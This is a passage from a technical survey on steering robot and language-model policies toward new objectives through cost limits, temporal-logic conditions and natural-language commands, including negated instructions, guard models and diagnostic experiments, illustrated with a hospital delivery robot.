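PLS guarantees, with a probability the designer chooses (say 95%), that every pair of targets it tries has an expected cost within the limit. Because the guarantee covers only the average cost of each pair, more than 5% of individual runs may still exceed the limit.

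If the limit is an average of 120 noisy seconds a night, a robot that is silent on nine nights and noisy for 20 minutes on the tenth meets it exactly. The limit still restricts how often bad nights can occur. Since noisy time cannot be negative, the share of nights with at least c noisy seconds is at most 120/c, so at most one night in five can have ten noisy minutes or more. To guarantee at most one such night in 100, the staff would have to lower the average limit to six seconds, which might rule out most useful trips.

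A limit on average cost can express some ends exactly. "Enter the ward on at most one night in 100" becomes a limit of 0.01 if a night with any entry has a cost of one and every other night has a cost of zero. Plain expected scores cannot express this end, but a cost limit can because its threshold applies after the averaging. Checking that a robot meets the limit takes many nights, since a robot that enters the ward on 2% of nights, twice the limit, still has a 13% chance of going 100 nights without an entry.

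A limit that must hold on every run needs a different construction. The designer can add the night's running total of noise to the state, define the proposition "over 120 seconds", and treat it as a condition to avoid, as GenZ-LTL does with forbidden regions. V_h then depends on the worst moment of the run, so a silent night cannot make up for a noisy one. If the number of seconds is a parameter, as in PlatoLTL, the staff could change the limit from night to night, provided training covered the values they choose.

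No policy can guarantee such a limit if events outside its control can break it, such as someone knocking over the robot's trolley. A learned policy will also sometimes fail when it could have succeeded, as GenZ-LTL did in 3 to 7% of its long runs. A separate device that stops the motors after 120 noisy seconds would enforce the limit on the robot's own noise whatever the policy had learned, but the meals would not arrive on nights when the device stopped the robot.

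## Natural-language commands

A sentence can state any of the six kinds of change the hospital staff might want, from "go to the laundry" to "keep off freshly mopped floors". It can also state ends that other formats cannot. "Come back by the other corridor" expresses a preference that no Markov reward can represent, and "take the middle route" selects R2, a route that no weighting of speed and quiet selects.

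A policy can follow only the distinctions that its training tied to different behaviour. If the recorded trips labelled "go to the kitchen quietly" used the same mix of routes as those labelled "go to the kitchen", a policy that imitates them will treat the two commands alike. This fault is easy to miss because a language format can express "stay out of the ward" even if the robot has never learned to obey it.

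### From a sentence to an action

A network has to turn an instruction into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, before it can use it. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) did this for an agent that walks to objects in a 3D game. One network reads the instruction and updates a list of 256 numbers after each word. The final list is the embedding, which strengthens some features of the camera image and weakens others. Another network estimates the value of each action from the result. Training used hindsight relabelling with labels in words, such as "Go to the blue torch".

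Chan and colleagues compared this agent with one that had an unrelated code for each instruction. With single destinations, both succeeded in 80% of episodes. When instructions combined two destinations, the agent that read the words succeeded in 97% and the other in 24%. The agent that read words also succeeded in 83% of episodes with combinations it had never trained on. It had similar embeddings for instructions that shared a colour or an object, so what it learned from one instruction carried over to others. An agent with a sentence encoder pretrained on ordinary text still succeeded 66% of the time when a synonym replaced one word of a single-destination instruction.

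The same closeness does harm when similar sentences call for different behaviour. Let z₁ and z₂ be the embeddings of two instructions, a(s, z) the action in state s, and L the fastest rate at which the action can change with the embedding. Then

‖a(s, z₁) − a(s, z₂)‖ ≤ L ‖z₁ − z₂‖.

If the embeddings are identical, the policy takes the same actions for both commands in every state. If they are merely close, the policy can still act differently on them, but only if L is large. Training is unlikely to make L large unless the two sentences lead to different actions in the data. This problem can arise in practice because commands with different meanings can share most of their words, as "Hand me the knife" and "hand me anything but the knife" do.

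A vision-language-action model processes the words and the image together through many layers, and the policy can lose the instruction even if the instruction's embedding is distinct. *LangForce* (2026) trained such a model without any instructions, and it succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% with instructions. The difference was small because the scene alone usually showed which task to do.

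Instructions matter more when the scene doesn't reveal the task. In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) withheld the instruction from π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, on ten tasks set in the same scene. Success fell from 95% to 14%, although the missing input was itself unfamiliar to the model. Li also converted π0's internal representation of each task back into tokens, the units of text it reads. The resulting strings made no sense to a person, but the best of them could replace the original instructions and still produce the right behaviour in 66 to 98% of runs, depending on the set of tasks.

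### Commands that exclude something

*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots follow commands that specify what to leave out. Its benchmark, NegaBench, has ten simulated scenarios, two for each of five kinds of exclusion. Every negated command has affirmative counterparts in the same scene, which makes it easy to distinguish a failure to follow the exclusion from a lack of skill. A run counts as a success only if the robot completes the task and respects every exclusion.

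The first policies tested had been trained only on affirmative commands. π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded in 92.77% of affirmative trials but only 2.60% of negated ones. For π0 the figures were 68.20% and 15.40%, and for GR00T, another vision-language-action model, 71.09% and 1.05%. A policy that ignored the exclusion and picked one of two drinks at random would be right about half the time. π0.5 did far worse, which suggests that naming an object made the robot more likely to pick it.

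Their remedy, NegaAlign, needs no demonstrations of negated commands. It works as follows:

1. Pair each negated command with an affirmative one that satisfies it and one that violates it. "Pick up the drink that is not red" goes with "pick up the green drink" and "pick up the red drink".
2. Insert small trainable layers into the middle of the vision-language model and leave the rest unchanged. Each layer replaces a word's internal representation h with h + gΔh, where Δh is a learned shift and g is a gate between zero and one.
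3. Train the gate to open for negated commands and close for affirmative ones. Train the shift to move a negated command towards the one that satisfies it.
4. Run the original model on the same image with the satisfying and the violating command, and find the parts of the image that it represents most differently. Train the new layers so that the negated command produces the same representation of those parts as the satisfying one.

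The last step reflects the fact that words influence actions in these models mainly by changing how the model represents the image. When Li and colleagues stopped the action module from reading the words directly, its actions still differed between the satisfying and violating commands. The difference almost disappeared when they stopped the image representations from drawing on the words. Without the fourth step, success on negated commands was only 21.35%. Replacing the gated layers with ungated ones kept success on negated commands at 86.65%, but success on affirmative commands fell to 40.52%.

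The full method raised π0.5's success rate on negated commands to 88.45% and left its success rate on affirmative commands at 92.51%. The table gives the results by kind of exclusion.

| Kind of exclusion | Example | π0.5 before | π0.5 with NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Any food except the chips | 3.50% | 77.50% |
| Attribute | A drink that is not red | 0.50% | 94.50% |
| Comparison | A cup, but not the nearest | 7.00% | 78.00% |
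| Destination | The tomato, but not into the box | 0.00% | 93.50% |
| Several at once | A dumbbell, neither the red one nor the biggest | 2.00% | 98.75% |

The combined exclusions are easier to follow than they look. In the dumbbell example, the red dumbbell is also the biggest, so a robot that follows either exclusion follows both.

Training on demonstrations of negated commands gave almost the same result, 88.60%, but took 179.9 hours instead of 4.6. NegaAlign helped the other models less, raising GR00T to 57.75% and π0 to 63.30%. Li and colleagues also had a separate vision-language model rewrite each command in affirmative form before π0.5 received it. Success on negated commands reached 55.70%, but success on affirmative commands dropped to 71.58%. Some rewrites lost the exclusion, turning "any food except the chips" into "any food".

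On a real robot arm, NegaAlign raised π0.5's success on five negated household commands from 31 of 250 trials (12.4%) to 222 (88.8%). The robot never put a bowl in the microwave while avoiding the stainless-steel one before the change, but did so in 48 of 50 trials afterwards. The hardest command, to hand over some tableware but not the knife, improved from 17 to 37 successes out of 50. The robot still handed over the knife in 21 of 25 trials when someone asked for it, so it had not simply learned to avoid knives.

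These results concern the choice of a target more than constraints on the path. Every negated command in the benchmark has an acceptable affirmative equivalent, and NegaAlign teaches the policy to treat the two alike. Li and colleagues also tested the policy on the same 13 negated commands used in the simulated training, so the results don't show whether it would understand a new exclusion. For the hospital robot, "go to the kitchen, but not through the ward" could be paired with "take R2", but that pairing would be useless in a building with different corridors.

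### Paths and manner

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested instructions about how to do a task. They collected failed runs from five vision-language-action models and had another model write a short correction for each, such as moving the gripper further left. They then repeated each run from the same starting point with the correction, with the opposite correction, or with no correction and a new random seed.

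For three general-purpose models, the plain retry succeeded in 28.2% of cases, the correction in 12.8% and the inverted correction in 11.8%. The corrected runs kept the original random seed, which may explain part of their gap with the retries. But both kinds of correction used that seed, and the success rate was only one percentage point higher with the correct advice than with the inverted advice. For two models designed to follow instructions more closely, the rates were 11.2%, 6.8% and 3.4%, in the same order. Advice from a second model throughout the run also lowered success in all five models.

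Park and colleagues suspected the training data, in which a single sentence usually describes a whole run. The label stays the same while the robot approaches, grasps and carries an object, so the robot has little opportunity to learn what words about movement mean. The researchers divided 43,771 recorded runs into segments and described each one separately, without changing the recorded actions. Models trained on these descriptions moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of cases. Comparable models without the new descriptions did so in about 53%, where chance would give 50%.

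This ability did not extend to stricter tests. In one, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and only the instruction specified which side was open. The robot reached the carrot in some runs, but each time its gripper passed over the barrier. In two other tests, the instruction specified which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on. When the models with the new training completed these tasks, they followed the instruction in only 35.3% and 44.4% of cases, no better than chance. Most of the new descriptions were about the direction of movement, and few mentioned parts of objects or sides of approach. The tests covered only short tasks with one simulated robot, but a hospital robot would face a similar problem if nothing in the camera image marked the ward as forbidden.

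Broader descriptions help with more kinds of manner. In *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed instructions for 47,159 recorded runs, specifying things such as which arm moves, where it makes contact and how an object turns. The average instruction grew from 9.3 words to 96.8. They trained policies on different mixtures of detailed and ordinary instructions, then tested them on a real two-armed robot. The table compares ordinary instructions with the best mixture, which was half detailed and half ordinary. Scores run from 0 to 100.

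| What the instruction specifies | Ordinary instructions | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object | 22 | 40 |
| Pose of the object, standing or lying | 24 | 47 |
| Approach from above or the side | 60 | 78 |
| Direction of rotation | 76 | 86 |
| Left or right arm | 60 | 64 |
| Left arm with the right-hand bowl, a new combination | 0 | 10 |

The scores include partial credit for completed steps, so a score of 78 for approach direction doesn't mean that the robot approached correctly 78% of the time. The policy trained only on detailed instructions averaged 54.4 on the familiar tasks, compared with 62.7 for the one trained on the mixture. Hu and colleagues suggest that ordinary instructions teach the policy what the task is, and detailed ones teach it how to do the task.

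Han, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVLA*, changed the policy as well as the data. A policy trained only to place a bottle, for example, can treat placing it with the label facing right, front or back as the same task. They therefore represent an action with two codes, a coarse one for the goal and a fine one for details such as direction and distance, and train the model to write out both parts of the instruction before acting. They report that the model follows such details much more reliably, both in simulation and on a real arm.

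A policy may usually follow a path instruction without having learned an exact rule. A temporal-logic formula defines what counts as entering the ward, whereas the meaning of a sentence depends on how the network has learned to respond to it.

### How much quieter

"Be quieter" doesn't specify by how much. If the robot has been taking R1, both R2 and R3 would be quieter, and the command doesn't indicate which to take. A user who sets a weight or a cost limit has to choose a number, but when the user gives a sentence instead, whoever labelled the training data or designed the system makes that choice.

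*Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses a language model to convert spoken requests into multipliers for quantities such as the robot's speed and force. By default, "faster" doubles the speed and "gentler" halves the force. Phrases such as "a little" or "way too" adjust the size of the change, and the model can indicate that the robot needs to ask a follow-up question.

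If the hospital robot made 120 seconds of noise a night and followed the same rule, "be quieter" would halve the target to 60 seconds. Repeating the request on the next two nights would reduce it to 15 seconds, which might rule out most deliveries. The rule is predictable, but users have to know it to get what they want.

A sentence can also contain a number, as in "make at most two minutes of noise". The policy must have learned how the number should affect its behavior. MAESTRO, for instance, trained its language model on prompts that contained percentages. A robot that has learned only "quietly" has not been taught to behave differently when the limit changes from two minutes to three.

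Vagueness about the task itself can cause more trouble. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) found that when π0.5 received the command "Put the apple away", the arm moved at random before turning to the task. Overly detailed commands and paraphrases also made it perform worse. By contrast, *APT* (2026) changed the verbs and nouns in π0.5's instructions about familiar objects and found almost no loss in performance. The two tests used different tasks and wordings, so a policy that handles one set of paraphrases may fail on another.

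### New objectives from known words

Language has an advantage over formats restricted to a fixed list of objectives or propositions because it can name a new objective by combining known words. The hospital robot doesn't need to have been trained on the whole command "keep off freshly mopped floors." It might have learned from ordinary images what a mopped floor looks like and from other commands what "keep off" means, but it also has to combine the two and turn the result into a route.

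Some evidence suggests that policies can do this. Chan and colleagues' agent followed most new pairs of destinations. *π0.7* (2026) reports that a general-purpose robot model can combine what it has learned in new ways without further training. The model's training prompts included detailed language, facts about each recorded run and images of subgoals. *APT*'s policy could complete two familiar tasks in a row from a single prompt describing both.

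Li's 2025 experiments with π0 show how such combinations can fail. The model had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on top of a cabinet, but it could not put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. Across 20 tasks of this kind, it succeeded 9% of the time. None of the three other models tested exceeded 21%, though they had succeeded about 95% of the time on the original tasks.

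π0 did have the necessary movements. For each original task, Li averaged the model's internal representations of the instruction over 20 demonstrations, giving T₁ for the task that supplied the first movement and T₂ for the one that supplied the second. During the new task, Li added

(1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

to the representation of the instruction, with α rising from zero to one. This pushed the model towards the first task at the start and towards the second at the end. Success rose from 9% to 83%, so the sentence had failed to combine skills that the model already possessed. The models also tended to reach for the place where an object had stood in the demonstrations, even after it had moved. For them, the name of an object partly worked as the name of a location.

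*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these failures to the scene. If the demonstrations show a yellow cube being placed on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate, a policy can learn to repeat whichever combination the image suggests. If told to put the yellow cube on the green plate, it may still choose the yellow plate.

The CRAFT method keeps a recorded image and changes the instruction to a new combination. No recorded action matches this pair, but another recording shows the skill that the new instruction requires at that moment. CRAFT represents the skill separately from the visual situation, so it can combine the skill representation from the altered pair with the situation from the other recording and train the policy to reproduce that recording's action. This improved success on new combinations for three models in simulation and for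 one of them on a real robot.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* that policies given new combinations often failed to locate the right target but could still handle it once they were close. Guiding them to the target raised success by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75.0 on a real robot.

All of these combinations fill a familiar pattern with a new object, place or second task. "Keep off freshly mopped floors" is a bigger change, because it affects what the robot should do throughout the trip. The poor results on paths and on new pairings of arm and bowl are a reason to test such a command before relying on it. A user can still try it without adding a new reward, weight or detector.

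### Prohibitions and rules for language models

Language models learn from far more varied text than robots do, but prohibitions can fail with them too. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. An example is to name the capital of France without using "Paris". Let P₀ be the probability that the model gives the word when nothing forbids it. Across 40,000 answers, the chance of a violation was roughly

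p = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 P₀)).

This gives about 5% when P₀ is close to zero and 45% when it is close to one. The prohibition therefore helped a great deal even when the model would otherwise have used the word at least 80% of the time, though it worked least well in those cases.

Naming the forbidden word made it more likely in 27% of the prompts where the prohibition failed and 13% of those where it succeeded. Failures were rare among prompts with P₀ below 0.2, but in those failures the prohibition raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. In most failures, the prohibition reduced the probability too little or hardly changed it. When P₀ was at least 0.8, the prohibition lowered the probability by 0.90 in successes and only 0.19 in failures.

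Rana found that the model paid about as much attention to the prohibition in failures as in successes. The two diverged in the last few of the model's 28 layers. When Rana replaced the internal state there with one from a run without the prohibition, the forbidden word became more likely in successes and less likely in failures. Rana suggests naming a category instead of the specific word, as in "do not mention any cities", but did not test this. The experiment covers one model and one-word answers, so the percentages may not apply to larger models or longer tasks.

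Developers also give language models entire sets of rules at run time. Many of these rule sets go to *guard models*, which check the output or actions of another model. *LPG* (2026) describes guard models that read a policy (here a written set of rules, not a controller) in ordinary language, so an organisation can change its rules without retraining the guard. The same action can be acceptable under one set of rules and a violation under another.

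*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) teaches this distinction with a purpose-built dataset of 10,939 training examples, each with between 1 and 100 rules. Some examples keep the behaviour and change a rule so that the verdict changes, while others keep the rules and change the behaviour. Further examples reorder or renumber the rules, which should leave the verdict unchanged. The dataset ties differences in wording to differences in output, much as the segment descriptions did for robots.

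Models with general language ability still need such training. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) found that existing guard models did not generalise well to violations of task-specific rules, although a small model trained to detect them was accurate.

*SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten frontier language models and five guard models on written safety policies. It separately measured how well they understood single rules, worked out how rules depend on each other, and applied concepts that the policy defines. The models were far from reliable, especially on the last two. A hospital's rules could easily involve both. One rule might keep the robot out of quiet zones at night, another might define a quiet zone as any corridor within ten metres of an occupied bed, and a third might lift the restriction during a fire. Checking each rule separately improved the results, but someone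 still has to decide which rule takes priority when rules conflict.

A guard model also has an easier task than a policy that must act on the rules, because it can reject a trip through the ward without finding another route to the kitchen. Like the formula "not ward until kitchen", a rule against entering the ward doesn't rank R2 and R3.

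## Finding why a new end is not followed and what to do about it

Suppose the staff ask the hospital robot for quiet and it takes R1, the noisy route. The request may not be expressible in the robot's goal format, training may never have tied that input to quiet behaviour, or the robot may have set off correctly and then failed. Checking these causes in that order saves work, because driving practice cannot help a robot whose input has no way to express "quiet".

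### Checking what the format can state

As with any listed change, the engineer writes the request as a ranking of two behaviours and looks for an input that produces that ranking. The engineer can do this by hand for coordinates or weights. For learned features, the engineer needs to check the ranking by calculation, because the program that fits a task vector always returns one, even when the fit is poor.

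*Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni et al., 2025) describes the extreme case, in which the reward has nothing in common with the features and its fitted version is zero everywhere. This would happen in the building where the corridor and the lift share the same features if the reward were 1 for each step in the lift and −1 for each step in the corridor. With equal data from the two places, the best fit is zero for both, so the policy receives the same input as if no end had been given. Comparing the fitted rewards with the true ones along the two behaviours reveals this before the robot moves.

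Any sentence passes this check as text, so for language policies the diagnosis depends mostly on experiments.

### Checking whether the input changes the behaviour

The most direct experiment keeps the starting situation fixed and varies only the input. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with the robot model π0.5 in simulated table-top scenes. The model received new, feasible instructions in the scenes where it had learned its original tasks. It touched the newly named object in 30.8% of trials and completed the new task in 13.2%, but it completed the scene's old task in 60.9%. With no instruction, it still completed its original tasks in 51.7% of trials. This rate was only 10.2% in the group of tasks that all share one scene, because the task could not be identified from the image alone.

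When the object that the old task used was also removed, success on the new instructions rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in one group of tasks. So in many of the earlier failures, the robot had the skill for the new task but did the old one.

A policy can respond to its input and still choose the wrong task. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 381 trials that changed the instruction or the scene for the robot policy π0.5. In 69% of them, the robot carried out a behaviour from its training demonstrations instead of what the changed situation required, and in only 4% did its movements become incoherent. When the researchers swapped two objects, the robot often went to whatever now stood in the named object's old place. If they also shifted that wrong object by a few centimetres, the robot adjusted its reach, so its vision and motor control were working.

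To confirm this, they replaced the internal state that the action module reads with one computed for a different task. The arm then finished nearer that task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none when the state was left unchanged. It never completed the other task, so the experiment shows which part of the network determines the target but does not provide a reliable way to change that target.

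When the end is given as weights, the same experiment is to run the policy at many weightings and record the outcomes. The usual summary scores can hide whether the policy follows the weights. de las Heras Molins and colleagues compared a policy that receives weights with two that do not, an ordinary single-objective policy and a multi-objective one without the weight input. They trained 30 copies of each on three games and tested the best ones at 30 weightings. For the policies without weights, the table gives the better of the two in each column. For each weighting, *expected utility* takes the highest weighted score among all the outcomes collected.

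| Game | Hypervolume, no weight input | Hypervolume, weight input | Expected utility, no weight input | Expected utility, weight input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team battle game | 1.33 | 0.37 | 2.31 | 1.69 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 5.71 | 5.82 |

In two of the three games, a policy that no user can steer does better on both scores. This can happen because neither score depends on which weighting led to which outcome. For example, a faulty hospital robot that takes R3 when the staff ask for speed and R1 when they ask for quiet would get the same scores as a correct robot, because it produces the same set of outcomes.

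Their remedy is to calculate, separately for each objective d, the *rank correlation* between its weight and its return:

ρ_d = cov(R(w_d), R(v_d)) / (σ_R(w_d) · σ_R(v_d)).

R replaces each value with its position in the sorted list, w_d is the weight on the objective, and v_d is the return the policy earned on it. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always brings a higher return, and −1 means the reverse. At ten speed weights from 0.05 to 0.95, the correct hospital robot scores 0.87 and the faulty one −0.87. (The correct robot falls short of 1 because it produces only two different speeds.)

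In Tetris, the three correlations were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70. In the battle game they were 0.52, 0.74 and 0.06, so the weight on destroying towers had almost no effect. One Snake objective scored 0.96 and another scored −0.66, so asking for more of the second tended to produce less of it. An average over objectives would have hidden this. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that the design of the rewards, the training or the game itself could be responsible.

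A high correlation shows that the policy responds to the weights it has, but is no evidence about ends that those weights can't express. For example, the correct hospital robot scores 0.87 but never takes R2. A low correlation can also come from inputs outside the training range, such as trade-offs outside PrefDT's attainable band, so the test is worth repeating well inside that range.

### Separating a wrong aim from a failed attempt

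If the input does change the behaviour, the next thing to record is how far each attempt gets. In one group of tests in *From Intention to Execution*, Fang and colleagues added a negated phrase about an object irrelevant to the task, which left the correct action unchanged. They scored aim and success separately, so the results show which of the two got worse.

| Model | Near the right object, before and after | Task finished, before and after |
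|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 95.9% → 71.9% | 46.5% → 22.2% |
| π0, without its earlier robot training | 91.4% → 79.9% | 63.2% → 39.2% |
| Magma | 96.6% → 79.2% | 27.7% → 14.2% |
| SpatialVLA | 100% → 71.9% | 22.9% → 22.9% |

The extra words made the fine-tuned π0 worse both at approaching the right object and at completing the task once it got there. Of the trials in which it came near the right object, about 48% succeeded without the extra words and 31% with them. Improving only its grasping or only its reading of the instruction would not restore the lost performance. SpatialVLA completed as many tasks as before, even though it approached the right object less often.

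Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on paraphrased instructions. After this, unfamiliar verbs no longer affected its aim, but negated phrases still cut its success from 55.2% to 33.0%. PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, showed considerable understanding of such instructions when it was tested on them as questions before any robot training. Much of the problem therefore lies in connecting the words to actions.

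These tests show that irrelevant words can disturb a policy, but not whether it can obey a prohibition, since a policy that ignored the negated phrase would still have taken the right action. NegaBench tests whether a policy obeys a prohibition when choosing objects. Neither benchmark tests whether it avoids a forbidden route.

The equivalent record for the hospital robot shows which corridor it turned into and whether it arrived. If the robot is told "take R3", turns into R3 and stops at the heavy door, it needs practice with doors. If it turns into R1 instead, it has chosen the wrong route, and the remedies below apply.

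### Translating the request

The remedy that takes the least work is to keep the policy unchanged and convert the request into an input it already follows. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a simulated arm that pushes pucks. The researchers first trained a policy to reach any scene, given a compressed image of it. They then trained a second network to turn instructions such as "move blue puck North" into the compressed image of a suitable scene. This method left the pucks closer to their goals than three comparison methods did, including one that was given the objects' exact positions and also used intermediate goals.

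Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, translate text into a body pose for a simulated humanoid:

1. Render a large collection of poses from several angles and compute an embedding of each with a vision-language model.
2. Retrieve the poses whose embeddings best match the text, and adjust them to improve the match.
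3. Give the best pose to a policy that has learned to reach poses.

Translating text commands into goal poses earned higher returns on 205 of 256 tasks than training a comparable policy directly on many text commands. It also makes diagnosis easier, because a developer can look at the chosen pose. If the pose is wrong, the translation failed, and if the pose is right but the humanoid falls over, the control failed. However, Cachet and colleagues had to exclude tasks such as juggling and cycling because they have no natural final pose, and the same is true of a command like "Go quietly".

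A task vector can describe more than a final pose. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, start from a sentence and have a video model generate frames of the behaviour. An image-matching model then replaces each frame with the most similar observation from the robot's own recordings. The task vector is the average of the features over those observations:

w = average of φ(s) over the matched states.

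This takes about 25 seconds. On 25 tasks with four simulated bodies, the resulting behaviour beat a baseline in 83.2% of comparisons judged by the language model GPT-4o. GenRL, which trains a new policy for each sentence in three to five hours, won 76.8%. When RLZero fails, the intermediate steps show why. For example, the video model could not produce a proper kick, and the matching model sometimes confused a walker's head with its legs or matched the background instead of the body.

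The average also discards order, so "trays, then kitchen" and "kitchen, then trays" give the same task vector unless the state includes a flag for the trays.

All three methods share a limit. Let J(π) be how well a policy serves the user's true end, G the set of inputs and T any translator. Then

J(π_T(request)) ≤ max over g in G of J(π_g).

Even a perfect translator can only pick the best behaviour that some input already produces. A program that sends several inputs in turn can build longer behaviours, as with waypoints, but each part must still be a behaviour that some input already produces.

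### One embedding for two formats

Translation can also happen inside the policy. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) used 54,000 recorded runs of a robot arm, only 7,000 of which had written instructions. Its method, GRIF, trains one network to embed the instruction and another to embed the first and last images of the run. Training makes the embeddings of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. A single policy then learns from either embedding, so it can train on all the runs and still follow written instructions.

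It matters that the second network gets both images, because "Move the pan to the left" describes a change, and a picture of the finished scene doesn't show where the pan started. When Myers and colleagues aligned the words with the final image alone, the robot failed almost completely. On 15 new instructions, GRIF matched or outperformed four other methods, and a policy trained only on the labelled runs completed none. Leaving out the unlabelled runs harmed the robot's handling of objects more than its understanding of instructions.

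Myers and colleagues note that GRIF is not well suited to instructions about how to do something, such as pouring water slowly. The hospital routes R1, R2 and R3, for example, have the same first and last images, so "quietly" has nothing to align with.

### Adjusting the task vector from experience

Tu and colleagues refit the task vector to scored recordings, which can find a better behaviour than the one the first fit selected. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues instead run the robot for a few episodes, score them with the true reward and change only the vector, which has hundreds of numbers compared with the network's millions.

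One of their methods, ReLA, splits the value of an action into a part the features capture and a remainder:

Q_r(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w + Q_(r − φ·w)(s, a).

The policy already predicts the first term, so a small new network learns only the second. The other method, LoLA, tries several vectors near the current one from the same starting state and moves towards those that lead to more reward.

Across 64 simulated tasks, the gains were typically 10 to 40% within a few tens of episodes. LoLA gained about 10% on simpler bodies and 40% on a humanoid in the first 20 episodes, without an initial drop. Within a few steps, retraining the humanoid's whole policy network destroyed much of what it had learned. LoLA, however, has to return the world to earlier states, which is possible in a simulator but not in a busy hospital. ReLA doesn't need to do this, though its performance sometimes fell at first. *Optimistic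 Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) also updates the vector while the robot works. Its method chooses runs likely to be informative about the reward, so a person has to supply fewer scores.

In the earlier lift example, the robot took the lift instead of going outside because its data came mostly from the corridor. A few scored trips would reveal the mistake, and lowering the weight from −0.1 to −0.13 would correct it. Distinguishing the lift from the corridor would still require a new feature.

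### Strengthening or widening the input

If the policy responds weakly to an instruction, a program can exaggerate the response. Fang, Feng and colleagues compute one action with the instruction and one without it, then use

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without),

where an ω above one amplifies the difference. With a separately trained policy supplying the action without an instruction, π0.5's success on new instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. If the instruction makes no difference at all, the bracket is zero and no value of ω helps.

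New training data can then teach the missing distinction without a change of goal format, but more of the old data is not enough. When Chen, Hou and colleagues trained on 25% to 100% of the original demonstrations, success was always at least 34 percentage points lower on changed tasks than on familiar ones. They therefore added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different actions in different scenes. On a real robot arm, with 400 demonstrations in each case, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 trials.

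The scene has to show which action is right. An early version mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. A hospital robot that has to choose a route by travel time would likewise need travel times among its inputs.

When the format is too narrow, the designer can add an input and distil again. For example, the developers of the cube-turning hand in *PlayPolicy* could offer five levels of gentleness by adding gentleness to the planner's scoring rule and running the planner at each level. This would produce about 6.5 million training examples, five times as many as before, and would still need no new robot time if the recordings include gentle motions. The user could then change gentleness without further training, but the next unforeseen objective would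 require repeating the whole process.

Planning at run time avoids that cycle but makes every decision slower. *DynaGuide* (2025) is a compromise for policies that generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. A separate model predicts where the action would lead and steers the process towards the desired outcome. The policy needs no goal input, and its parameters stay the same. Like a planner, this method depends on how well the model predicts outcomes in unfamiliar situations.

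### Learning a reward from language

Another approach translates the sentence into a reward and trains a new policy on it, which can produce behaviour that no existing input produces. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) tested this in simulated houses with commands such as "go to X" and "move X to Y". Their network takes the command and the current view and outputs a reward. During training, they compute the best policy for the current reward, compare how often that policy and the demonstrations visit each place, and adjust the reward to reduce the difference.

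In houses outside the training data, an exact planner using the learned reward succeeded in 36.4% of tasks, while a policy trained to copy the optimal actions succeeded in 8.5%. Fu and colleagues explain that the reward for "go to the fruit bowl" only has to detect fruit bowls, while a policy has to produce a different route in every house.

However, the exact planner had a complete map. When DQN, a standard learning algorithm of the time, had to find the behaviour by trial and error, success fell to 8.0%, or 14.9% with hints computed from the map. Its initial random moves almost never reached the reward. The learned rewards were also imperfect, and a common error was to reward the robot for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

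Retraining therefore removes the limit of the old inputs but brings back the extra training that a conditioned policy was meant to avoid. This kind of reward also depends only on the command, the current view and the action. It could penalise the robot for having the ward in view, but it could not enforce a ten-minute limit unless the view included a clock.

### A quiet route, never through the ward, within ten minutes

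Suppose R1 takes 4 minutes, R2 takes 9 and R3 takes 12, and the staff ask for "a quiet route, never through the ward, there within ten minutes". Only R2 meets both limits. If R2 is closed, the staff would rather the meal arrive late than go through the ward, so they rank the routes R2 ≻ R3 ≻ R1.

The robot takes sentences as input, so it accepts the request, and it goes by R3 on 18 of 20 trips. The staff then change one phrase at a time. The robot still takes R3 when they remove "within ten minutes", and also when they change "never through the ward" to "always through the ward". It had been responding only to "quiet", and it avoided the ward only because R3 doesn't pass through it. When the staff say "take the middle route", it takes R2 on 19 of 20 trips and arrives in nine minutes. The robot can therefore follow R2, and an instruction exists that selects it, so the fault is that training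 never tied the other two phrases to any behaviour.

Translation is then the easiest fix because it needs no training. A short program with a table of the routes discards those that cross the ward or take too long, picks the quietest of the rest and sends "take the middle route". But the policy still gets no information about the ward or the deadline. If a trolley blocks R2 halfway along, the robot may detour through the ward unless the program detects the problem and sends another command.

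If such requests are common, the designer could widen the format. Weights on noise, minutes and entering the ward look sufficient. Taking noise as 10 minus the quiet score, and charging 1 per point of noise, 3 per minute and 20 for the ward, the routes cost

R1: 10 + 12 + 20 = 42,  R2: 6 + 27 = 33,  R3: 0 + 36 = 36.

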